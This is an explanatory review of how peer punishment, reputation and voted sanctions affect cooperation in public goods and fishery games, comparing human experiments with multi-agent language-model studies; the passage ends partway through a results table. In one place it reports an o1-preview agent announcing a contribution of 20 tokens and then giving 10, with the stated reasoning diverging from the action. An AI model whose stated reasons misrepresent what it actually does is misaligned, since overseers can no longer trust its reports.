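# Punishment, reputation and voted penalties as supports for cooperation among language-model agents

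## The games, the sanctions and what they do among people

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. Crews that fish the same lake face one. Economists have long studied these dilemmas by having volunteers play small games for real money, and they have repeatedly found that groups cooperate more when their members can penalise one another. In the past few years, researchers have begun to run the same games with language models. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It acts as an agent when other software repeatedly prompts it for decisions and carries them out. The researchers want to know whether sanctions keep cooperation up among such agents, whether the agents go on paying to punish, and how much the answers depend on the model.

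### Two games

In a public goods game, players put tokens into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally, whoever paid in. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version that later studies, including some with language models, have taken over. Each of n players receives y tokens per round. Player i contributes g_i of them and earns

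π_i = y − g_i + a(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n), where a < 1 < na.

The number a is what every player gets back for each token in the pot. A contributor loses on each token paid in because a is below 1, but the group gains because na is above 1. Fehr and Gächter set n at 4, y at 20 and a at 0.4, so the group receives 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, and the contributor gets back 0.4 of a token.

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44, and the others earn 24 each. Free-riding means benefiting from others' cooperation while contributing little or nothing, and in a single round it earns more than contributing, whatever the others do. Some papers, including *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with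 language models, write the formula with a multiplier α on the pot, which N players then divide. The two versions are equivalent when a = α/N, so a multiplier of 1.6 among four players gives a = 0.4. If the multiplier stays fixed, each extra player lowers the return on one's own token and makes free-riding more tempting.

In a common-pool resource game, players harvest from a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they overuse it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built one for language models called GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The software then publishes every catch, the agents talk freely, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses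 and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. GovSim also has pasture and polluted-river scenarios that use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues define a sustainability threshold, the largest total catch from which the stock can recover by the next month. With h tons in the lake, it is the largest x for which 2(h − x) ≥ h, or half the stock. A full lake therefore supports a catch of 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If one agent takes 20 while the rest take 10, 40 tons remain, the lake recovers only to 80, and the safe catch drops to 8 tons each. The greedy agent gains 10 tons but then loses 2 a month for as long as the group holds the stock at 80, so the gain is gone after five months. GovSim differs in this way from the public goods game, where free-riding doesn't reduce what the next round can yield. Even a wholly selfish fisher has some reason for restraint if the game lasts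 long enough and the others don't empty the lake first.

In the original experiments, agents could sanction each other only by talking. Piatti and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in eight of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with seven and GPT-4-turbo with six. Most of the smaller models destroyed the stock in the first month. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the number of runs with full survival fell from eight to five. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the figures are more useful as a baseline for the method than as a measure of what models can do today.

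Collapse in GovSim is also poor evidence of selfishness. Piatti and colleagues trace most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-run effect of their catches. Survival improved markedly when the researchers added to the prompt a sentence on what happens if everyone takes more than the threshold. In their *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery with three runs per model and found that large models could keep the fish stock from collapsing with or without that sentence, while small ones failed without it. A sanction changes what an agent stands to gain, so it does little for an agent that cannot work out the long-run effect of its catches.

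### How a language model takes part

For each decision, the researcher's software sends the model a text prompt containing the rules, some of the history and a request for a choice. The software reads the number from the model's answer, computes everyone's payoffs and writes the next prompt. The model retains nothing between requests. An agent in round eight can take account of round three only if the software put round three into the prompt, either directly or from a memory store, a file of past observations from which the software picks relevant entries.

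The information agents receive affects the results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give each agent the rules, its own decisions, reasoning and results from the previous five rounds, and anonymised data about everyone else, but no hint of what to aim for. By round seven, round one has dropped out of the agent's own record. They also reshuffle the agents' labels every round, so no agent can follow a particular free-rider through the game. A model that never takes revenge under these conditions may have been unable to identify a target. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) likewise shows each agent only its own history and the anonymous contributions of the others. In GovSim, by contrast, agents see each other's individual catches and can discuss them.

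These experiments also differ from those with people in that a group usually consists of copies of one model, so its members differ only in their histories and in the randomness with which the model picks its words. A setting called "temperature" controls this randomness. Piatti and colleagues set it to zero to remove the randomness, while Teo kept it above zero because at zero the answers vary too little to resemble those of a human population. Five runs with one model are therefore not comparable to five groups of strangers, and small differences between such runs deserve caution.

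### When punishment deters

In costly punishment, a player pays to reduce another player's payoff. Each punishment point costs the punisher a fee and takes a larger or smaller fine from the target, depending on the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the common values of 1 token for the fee and 3 for the fine.

In the four-player game, a player who withholds w tokens keeps w and loses 0.4w from the pot, for a gain of 0.6w. Withholding all 20 tokens therefore gains 12. At those prices, four points take away 12 tokens and cancel the gain, while five take away 15 and leave the free-rider 3 tokens worse off than if they had contributed. In general, k points deter when 3k is greater than 0.6w, that is, when the others assign more than one point for every five tokens withheld. This works only if the free-rider expects the points. Punishment comes after the contributions are in, so an unexpected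 fine can only influence later rounds.

Punishment lowers the group's total earnings in the round in which it happens. A player who withholds 20 tokens reduces the total by 12, because the others lose 24 between them and the free-rider gains 12. Five punishment points then remove another 20 tokens, 5 in fees and 15 in fines. The group recovers those 20 tokens only if the free-rider starts contributing more. Each later round in which that player contributes everything instead of nothing adds 12 tokens to the total, so the group has recovered the loss by the second such round.

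Fehr and Gächter used a different design, in which each point took 10 percent of what the target had earned in the contribution stage. The fee rose with the number of points given to one person: 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three and 30 for the maximum of ten. A lone free-rider among full contributors earns 44 tokens, and three points reduce that to 30.8, just under the 32 each player earns under full cooperation. Three punishers who give one point each spend 3 tokens in total, whereas one punisher who gives all three spends 4. Splitting the points therefore saves tokens, which it does not do under a flat fee, so deterrence figures from the two designs are not directly interchangeable.

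### Who pays, and what happens at the end

If, under the flat fee, one of the three contributors buys all five points and the free-rider then contributes in full, the free-rider's 20 tokens bring each of the others 8 tokens a round. After one round, the punisher has spent 5 tokens and received 8, while the other two contributors have spent nothing and also received 8. So even when punishing is profitable for the punisher, they would rather someone else did it. Economists use the term second-order free-riding for cooperating but leaving the cost of punishing to others. If all three contributors wait for each other, nobody punishes the free-rider and the threat of punishment has no force.

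A known last round makes things worse. Paying to punish someone in the final round cannot improve later behaviour, so a player who cares only about money won't do it. Since everyone can foresee this, nobody has a selfish reason to contribute in that round either. But if conduct in the last round is already settled, punishing in the round before cannot improve it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter derived the prediction for their ten-round experiment that nobody would contribute or punish in any round. This argument, known as backward induction, holds only if there is a definite end and every player is rational and selfish and knows that the others are too. When players don't know which round is the last, even selfish ones can have reason to cooperate and to punish. The fishery has a similar problem, since fish left in the lake after the final month are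 worth nothing to anyone who knows that it is final.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models reason backwards from the end of a game. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters through the ten-round public goods game. The models cooperated more when the prompt described an indefinite horizon than when it described a fixed one, but they did not defect in the last round even when the prompt explicitly identified it. Teo concludes that the models react to the type of game without working backwards from its end. According to Teo, a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, found the opposite: cooperation collapsed in the final round. Qwen 2.5 is an older family of modest size, so it would be rash to expect stronger models to keep cooperating in a known last round. Any report on whether punishment works therefore has to state the horizon, meaning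 how many rounds a game lasts and what the players know about its end.

### Peer punishment, reputation and imposed penalties

Experimenters use three kinds of sanction, and the two problems just described, who pays and what happens at the end of the game, affect some more than others. Peer punishment is fully exposed to both. Each player decides alone whether to spend tokens on a fine, but everyone benefits from it.

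Reputation is a record of a player's past conduct that later partners can see and act on. Those partners can penalise a player by refusing help, giving less or choosing someone else. Refusing to give usually saves the sanctioner tokens, so they may need no other incentive, but it can damage their own record if others read it as selfishness. Reputation also requires players to keep recognisable identities, which shuffled labels prevent. Its effect weakens as a known end to the game approaches, because fewer partners remain to consult the record.

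When the group votes on a penalty or an enforcer imposes one, individual players no longer decide case by case whether to pay to fine someone. In the four-player game, an enforcer who reliably takes more than 0.6 tokens for each token withheld makes full contribution the selfish choice in every round, including the last. The penalty may also be restitution, which returns what was taken to the group or the shared stock, whereas an ordinary fine in these games destroys tokens. Somebody still has to adopt the rule and fund the enforcement, and the enforcer has to identify the right offender. Research with people covers both rules the experimenter sets and rules participants choose, and people who can pick between groups with and without sanctions tend to move gradually to the groups with sanctions.

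### What punishment does among people

Fehr and Gächter's experiment is the usual human benchmark for peer punishment. In early 1996, 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Players called "partners" stayed in the same group, while "strangers" changed groups at random every round. To prevent players from forming reputations, the software listed the other players' contributions in a new random order each time, so even partners could not tell who had free-ridden before. All players knew each part would last exactly ten rounds.

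| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

When players could punish each other, contributions were far above the predicted zero. In the partners' final round with punishment, 82.5 percent of players contributed their whole endowment, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it was removed. Eight of the ten partner groups came close to full cooperation with punishment, but the other two ended at averages of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens. Strangers never settled on a common standard, and their final contributions were scattered over the whole range.

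The two conditions also differed in what people could see, since players without punishment learned only the group's total contribution. The earlier working paper, Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), reports two extra sessions in which players without punishment saw every individual contribution. They contributed no more than those who had seen only the total.

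Players mostly punished low contributors, and punished them more heavily the further they fell short. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average. In 89 percent of the 125 cases where a partner was punished after contributing less than the full 20 tokens, that partner gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Among strangers the share was 78 percent. Punishment therefore both deterred free-riding and corrected it, and because it fell mainly on free-riders in the early rounds, less of it was needed later.

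In both treatments, groups at first earned less with punishment than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round onward, and roughly 20 percent more by the tenth. Strangers earned more with it only in the last two rounds, by about 10 percent at the end.

Self-interest does not easily explain why strangers punish free-riders, because the benefit of reforming one goes to people whom the punisher will probably never meet again. Fehr and Gächter made this problem clearer in a second experiment, published in 2002, with six rounds without punishment followed by six with it. In the design that Sigmund (2007) singles out, groups re-formed after every round and players knew they would never meet the same person twice. Contributions declined in the first half and rose quickly in the second. Sigmund remarks that punishing under these conditions looks like an altruistic act.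 People are willing to punish even when self-interest gives them no reason to, but a language model will not necessarily do the same.

Ten rounds may be too few to judge whether punishment is worth its cost. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in a 2008 experiment, described in Yong's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (2008). They put 207 people into fixed groups of three and gave each player 20 tokens a round. Every contributed token returned half a token to each member. Some groups played 10 rounds and others 50, and all players knew which. Where punishment was available, each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. A player who contributed nothing gained 10 tokens over contributing everything, so four points turned that gain into a loss.

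In the 10-round games, the option to punish raised contributions by about 3.6 tokens and lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens per round. In the 50-round games, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3 tokens per round. If Yong's figures are averages over all rounds, the payoff formula explains the difference. When all three players contribute one more token, each earns half a token more. The extra contributions were therefore worth about 1.8 tokens per player in the short games and 4.8 in the long ones, so punishment must have cost each player roughly 6.5 tokens a round in the short games and fewer than 2 in the long ones. Cooperation was higher in the long games, but the bigger change was that people nearly stopped needing to punish. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* quotes Gächter as saying that in the long run "punishment just works as a threat".

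Players who knew they had 50 rounds ahead of them contributed more and punished less severely in the first ten rounds than players who had only ten, so an experimenter cannot extrapolate from ten rounds to 50. Average earnings still plunged in round 50, when, as Yong describes it, people tried their luck or punished with impunity. Most experiments with language models last between 5 and 15 rounds, a range in which punishment often costs human groups more than it brings in. If punishment lowers earnings in those experiments, it might still raise them in a longer game.

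Later human studies support the pattern over time but complicate the conclusion. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) found that groups that could fine each other earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval, but their earnings then rose steadily. Earnings did not rise where players could express disapproval privately, and they fell where players could express it publicly. But Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, obtained high cooperation over many rounds without punishment, using only a message that appealed to the players' goodwill. This matters for agents that receive everything as text, because a few encouraging words in the prompt could produce cooperation that an experimenter credits to the fines.

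Engelmann and Nikiforakis question the 50-round result because its design restricted the punishment strategies open to players, which matters if players who can strike back start feuds. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, found that in some participant pools, people punished high contributors heavily enough to wipe out the gain in cooperation.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) report the widest test so far, which varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent, depending on the setting. Punishment was more effective in longer games, though how much more depended on whether the players could communicate.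 Experiments with language models also differ in whether players can communicate. GovSim allows open discussion, while players in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game are silent, so two experiments with the same number of rounds may still not be testing the same thing.

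## Groups that can choose to live under sanctions

In most experiments on punishment, the researcher decides whether players can punish each other. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players decide in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted for language models. Fines work less well on players who can leave to avoid them. Punishment reduces a group's payoffs most at the beginning, so players may leave before it has improved anyone's behaviour.

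### People who could leave

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment in which 84 people played 30 rounds in populations of 12. At the start of each round, every player joined either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to the group's pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and shared it among the group's members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group saw each other's contributions and could spend these tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient. Members of the sanction-free group kept their second 20 tokens. If nobody sanctioned, each player earned 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody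 contributed.

When a sanctioning group attracts more members, it gains potential punishers, but the return on each contributed token falls from 0.8 tokens in a group of two to 0.13 in a group of 12.

In the first round, only 36.9 percent of players joined the sanctioning group. They contributed more on average than players in the sanction-free group (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4), because many of them punished others immediately. A free-rider earned 49.7 tokens without sanctions and 30.2 with them, and more players free-rode in the sanction-free group in the second round. But free-riders depend on other players' contributions, so their earnings fell as contributions in that group collapsed. From the fifth round onward, players who contributed at least 15 tokens under sanctions earned more than players who contributed 5 or fewer without them. By the last round,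 92.9 percent of players had joined the sanctioning group. Over all 30 rounds, its members contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, compared with 2.9 in the sanction-free group.

Some of that gap could reflect who joined, since people inclined to contribute may also prefer a group with sanctions. Gürerk's figures on players who switched groups are more informative. Of those who moved from the sanction-free to the sanctioning group between two rounds, 80.3 percent raised their contribution, and 27.1 percent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Among newcomers, 62.9 percent also started punishing as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by contributing and leaving the punishment to others.

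Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results met all the researchers' preset criteria in five of them. In Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning group's final earnings were not reliably higher, and in Oxford only 63.9 percent of players chose sanctions in the last round. Unlike in the original experiment, more than half of the players in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round. Sanctioning groups again had early losses in every laboratory, but they earned more than groups without sanctions after round 5 in six laboratories and after round 10 in Valencia, so 15 rounds are enough to observe the reversal.

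### Reward against punishment

Players in the 2006 experiment assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, but only punishment seems to have raised contributions. In Gürerk's regression, each punishment token was associated with an increase of 0.44 tokens in the next contribution. The estimate for rewards was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Gürerk then tested punishment and reward separately in another 30-round experiment. Eight populations of 12 chose between a sanction-free group and one that could only punish, while six chose between a sanction-free group and one that could only reward. In the first round, 76.4 percent of players who could join a reward group did so, compared with 31.2 percent of those who could join a punishment group. In the last round, members of the punishment groups contributed 20.0 tokens on average, compared with 7.0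 in the reward groups. Of the 88 people in the punishment groups, 87 contributed everything in that round, even though they knew it was the last.

The rewards failed even though they were generous. According to Gürerk, each player could earn at most 92 tokens per round if everyone cooperated and rewarded. Full contribution provided 32 of these, so the 20 reward tokens that each player could give must have been worth 60 to the recipients, or 3 each. Gürerk observes that contributors mostly rewarded other contributors, which did little to discipline free-riders. Rewards also have to continue to keep people contributing, whereas a threat of punishment costs no tokens once everyone complies. Average contributions in the reward group fell slowly, from 11.5 tokens in the first 15 rounds to 8.6 in the last 15, so a shorter experiment could easily have missed how badly rewards would do.

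Rewards in the 2006 experiment have a one-to-one rate, so a reward only moves a token from one account to another. If all members give as many tokens as they receive, nobody is better off.

### Seven copies of one model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the multiplier, the endowments and the prices, but used seven agents, all copies of one model, and stopped after 15 rounds. They tested four conventional models and three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. They ran one of these, OpenAI's o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration had five runs, except o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one each because of the cost. A run cost about $55 with o1-preview and 28 cents with Llama-3.3-70B. The published prompts give the number of the current round but not the total, so the agents apparently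 did not know when the game would end.

In a group of seven, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it. An agent that withholds all 20 of its tokens gains about 15, so one punishment token from each of the other six agents is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices for the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or fewer | Earnings per round |
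|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
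| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |
| People, 2006 | 18.3 (sanctioning group only) | 92.9% (last round) | 1.66 | not reported | not reported |

Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini were at opposite extremes. Llama agents almost always chose sanctions, contributed nearly everything and never free-rode, while o1-mini agents mostly avoided sanctions and free-rode in 69.3 percent of their decisions. Unlike people, all the models preferred rewards to punishments.

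Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe Llama as matching or exceeding human contributions, but the human and model figures are not measured the same way. The human average of 18.3 tokens covers only the sanctioning group, and the human share of 92.9 percent was measured after 30 rounds, whereas the models' figures cover all agents over 15 rounds. A fairer comparison is Gürerk's punishment-only experiment, in which participants across both groups contributed an average of 10.9 tokens over the first 15 rounds. All four conventional models contributed more than that, and o3-mini at medium effort contributed about the same.

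Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mainly conclude that reasoning models cooperate less. The reasoning models in their experiment did cooperate less on average, and Li and Shirado found the same pattern across six games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. But the models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment differ in much besides reasoning, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI. When only the amount of reasoning varied, in o3-mini, contributions rose from 9.28 tokens at low effort to 12.57 at high effort. This trend doesn't fit the conclusion, though it is weak evidence because the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

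### Four trajectories

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds and quote the explanations agents had to give with each decision.

In the four conventional models, cooperation grew and then held steady. One Llama agent contributed 10 tokens at first as a compromise, 18 in round 3 and 20 by round 6. It argued that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", which is wrong because the agent gets back less than a quarter of each token it contributes. Some of Llama's apparent concern for the group could therefore come from miscalculating its own payoff.

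Cooperation among o1-mini agents fell towards zero. One agent joined the sanctioning group in round 1, contributed 10 tokens and finished the round at −10.71. Before sanctions it had more than 30 tokens, made up of the 10 it kept, 20 more from the second stage and a share of the pot, so fees and fines cost it over 40. It moved to the sanction-free group in round 2 and contributed nothing. By round 10 it had noticed that the others in its group were also contributing almost nothing, but it still saw no reason to leave. Early losses put people off sanctions too, but they came back once free-riding was no longer profitable.

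At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini barely changed. One medium-effort agent chose sanctions and contributed 10 tokens in all 15 rounds, repeatedly explaining that everyone else had done the same. In such a group, each agent earns 46 tokens a round, 6 fewer than if everyone contributed fully. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues remark that the agent did not consider that the game would end in round 15, but nothing in the published prompts indicates that round 15 was the last.

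The remaining two configurations, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, switched back and forth between cooperation and free-riding. The evidence for this fourth pattern is only two games, one per configuration. An o1-preview agent left the sanctioning group in round 4 for what it called a stable 40 tokens and later returned. In round 9 it received 19 reward tokens and earned 66 tokens in total, which it took as proof that mutual rewarding is profitable. But a full contributor can earn at most 52 tokens without rewards, so at least 14 of the 66 came from other members' accounts. In the final round, the same agent announced a contribution of 20 tokens and then gave 10, which is a good reason not to treat such explanations as a record of how the models decide.

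The researchers had GPT-4o sort the agents' explanations into 15 categories, with more than one allowed per explanation. When choosing a contribution, agents using the increasingly cooperative models appealed to cooperation in 91.5 percent of their explanations, compared with 28.1 percent for o1-mini agents. The o1-mini agents openly justified free-riding in 28.3 percent of theirs, compared with 0.1 percent for agents using the cooperative models. But the latter also cited maximising payoffs in 84.5 percent of these explanations, so they hardly presented their contributions as a sacrifice.

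### Whether the sanctions caused the cooperation

Sanctions may be popular only because members of the sanctioning group receive more tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the second 20 tokens only as an endowment for members of that group. If other agents didn't receive them, joining would earn an agent an extra 20 tokens a round, regardless of its view of punishment.

The results show that both groups received the second-stage tokens. The sample history in the paper's appendix shows a member of the sanction-free group receiving 20 tokens in the second stage, and the o1-preview agent's "stable" 40 tokens for contributing nothing are possible only with both endowments. The average earnings also fit this reading. With contributions of 5.39 tokens, o1-mini agents would have earned 43.2 tokens before sanctions if everyone received the second endowment, but 28.8 if only the 28 percent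 who chose sanctions received it, and they actually earned 39.8. Lo Iacono and colleagues state that the human experiment gave the tokens to both groups.

The agents may not have known this. The baseline prompt introduces the second stage under a heading that restricts it to the sanctioning group, and the alternative prompt, which the paper prints in full, mentions the extra tokens only for that group. An agent could have learned otherwise from the earnings of members of the sanction-free group, but with some models that group had hardly any members. Llama agents made 525 choices of group over their five runs and chose sanctions in all but two (99.62 percent). They may have done so partly because they mistakenly believed that only the sanctioning group received the extra tokens, although the Llama agent quoted in the paper said it chose that group because sanctions enforce cooperation.

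Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that models which joined the sanctioning group more often also contributed and earned more. Their experiment has no condition in which the same models play without such a group, so this pattern could also arise if models already disposed to contribute found sanctions attractive. The link with earnings is also weak. The three models that chose sanctions at least 97 percent of the time and did well are all conventional models, while o3-mini at medium effort chose sanctions every time and earned only 41.5 tokens.

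Rewards cannot have raised the earnings, because they only transfer tokens. They could still have encouraged contributions, but among people they failed to do so even at three times the value. Punishment is harder to judge, since the ratio of punishments to rewards does not reveal how much punishment there was. The published averages allow a rough estimate. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, rewards cancel out, and each punishment token destroys 4, so average earnings per round should be

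40 + 0.6c − 4p,

where c is the average contribution and p the average number of punishment tokens that an agent assigns. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 48.2 tokens without any punishment, and its agents earned 48.1. They kept up moderately high contributions while practically never punishing. Llama agents, however, earned about 4 tokens less than their contributions should have brought, which corresponds to roughly one punishment token per agent per round, slightly more than for o1-mini. Llama's ratio is low because its agents gave so many rewards. The punishment must also have varied between runs, since one Llama agent noted in round 13 that nobody in its group had yet used any.

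On the same estimate, GPT-4o-mini agents gained 9 tokens a round by cooperating and lost about 7 of them to punishment. Agents using o3-mini at high effort gained fewer than 8 tokens a round and lost nearly 11, so they ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Several results suggest that the conventional models would have contributed without the threat of punishment. Low levels of actual punishment would not be enough to show this, because among people the threat alone was eventually enough to deter free-riding. GPT-4o-mini agents chose the sanction-free group 41 percent of the time, and 83 percent of all their contributions were 15 tokens or more. Even if every contribution under sanctions was that high, so were at least about 59 percent of those in the sanction-free group. Fear of punishment appeared in only 13.5 percent of the cooperative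 models' explanations for their contributions. When the researchers cut the fine per punishment token from 3 tokens to 1, so that deterring a complete free-rider took 16 punishment tokens instead of 6, Llama agents contributed 18.80 tokens, no less than before.

The less cooperative models look more responsive to sanctions. In the o3-mini run at high effort, agents chose the sanction-free group 29.5 percent of the time, and 29.5 percent of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. The two figures are 52.4 and 51.4 percent for o1-preview, and 72.0 and 69.3 percent for o1-mini. The agents' explanations suggest that the low contributions came largely from agents that had chosen the sanction-free group. The o1-preview agent repeatedly planned to contribute 20 tokens under sanctions and nothing without them. Gürerk saw people do the same when they changed groups. However, the lack of sanctions may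 not have caused the low contributions, since an agent that has already decided to free-ride has good reason to pick the group where nobody can fine it. An experimenter would have to assign agents to the groups at random to separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of this choice.

### Other settings and newer models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their results by varying the game for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run per variation. Llama agents contributed between 18.47 and 18.80 tokens when the multiplier changed to 1.2 or 2.5, the fine fell to 1, or the fee rose to 3. With a first-stage endowment of 40 tokens, they contributed 86 percent of it, a little less than usual. The o1-mini agents remained mostly free-riders, but their results varied more. They contributed least, 1.43 tokens, when the multiplier was 2.5, the setting in which cooperation would have benefited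 the group most. With an endowment of 10 tokens, they contributed about half of it and chose sanctions 50.5 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. The share of free-riders in that variation means little, because the researchers kept the free-rider cut-off at 5 tokens, which was half the endowment.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the prompt as a story about a community project, with an "Accountable" and an "Independent" group. Llama's behaviour did not change. The share of free-riding decisions among o1-mini agents dropped from 69.3 to 45.7 percent, although they chose sanctions no more often. The researchers take this as support for their original finding because o1-mini was still far less cooperative than Llama. But a drop of a third is large for a change of wording, though it may be chance variation in a single run.

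These models all date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The closest successor, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), adapts the same family of human experiments but adds managers and elections, so its results would not settle whether current models choose sanctions for themselves.

Evidence from other games gives some reason to expect different results. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), apparently the benchmark that Teo attributes to Affonso, found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was the best predictor of its cooperation. Cooperation fell 33-fold across OpenAI's generations and rose sevenfold across Google's. The only reasoning models in the 2025 experiment were OpenAI's,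 so its central result could reflect that company's training as much as reasoning itself. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first. But in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated readily with generous partners and rarely with extortionate ones. For models like these, the conduct of a sanctioning group's first few members could matter a great deal.

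## Peer punishment in the standard four-player game

When agents can choose whether to be subject to sanctions, the effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from differences between the agents who choose them and those who don't. With fixed groups, the experimenter avoids this problem by running the same game with and without a punishment stage and comparing contributions. Teo did this with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, using the rules of an experiment that Herrmann and colleagues ran with people in 16 cities.

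### People in 16 cities

Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 undergraduates play in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The contribution stage was the same as Fehr and Gächter's, but each punishment point cost the punisher a flat 1 token and the punished player 3. After seeing everyone's contributions, a player could give each of the others up to ten points. Nobody learned who had punished them.

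The study made antisocial punishment a standard topic, meaning the punishment of players who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was lightest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, people punished such players as harshly as they punished free-riders. Punishment of free-riders varied much less from city to city.

Averaged over the ten rounds, punishment raised contributions from 9.3 to 18.0 tokens in Boston and from 4.9 to 14.1 in Melbourne. In Athens, people contributed 6.4 tokens without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment produced an at least weakly significant increase in 11 of the 16 cities. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). One likely reason is that contributing more offers little protection if high contributors get punished too. Low contributors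 who were punished also raised their contributions less where antisocial punishment was common.

Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Across all the cities, people who had been punished more in one round gave out more of it in the next, although the effect was clear in only seven cities when each was analysed separately. Herrmann and colleagues also consider other motives, such as wanting to do better than the others or resenting people whose generosity makes one look bad. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

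### Six sizes of one model

Teo formed each group from four copies of one model and ran 24 groups per configuration. The table gives the results for the versions trained to follow instructions, by number of parameters (the values adjusted during training).

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Punishment received and given next (correlation) |
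|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
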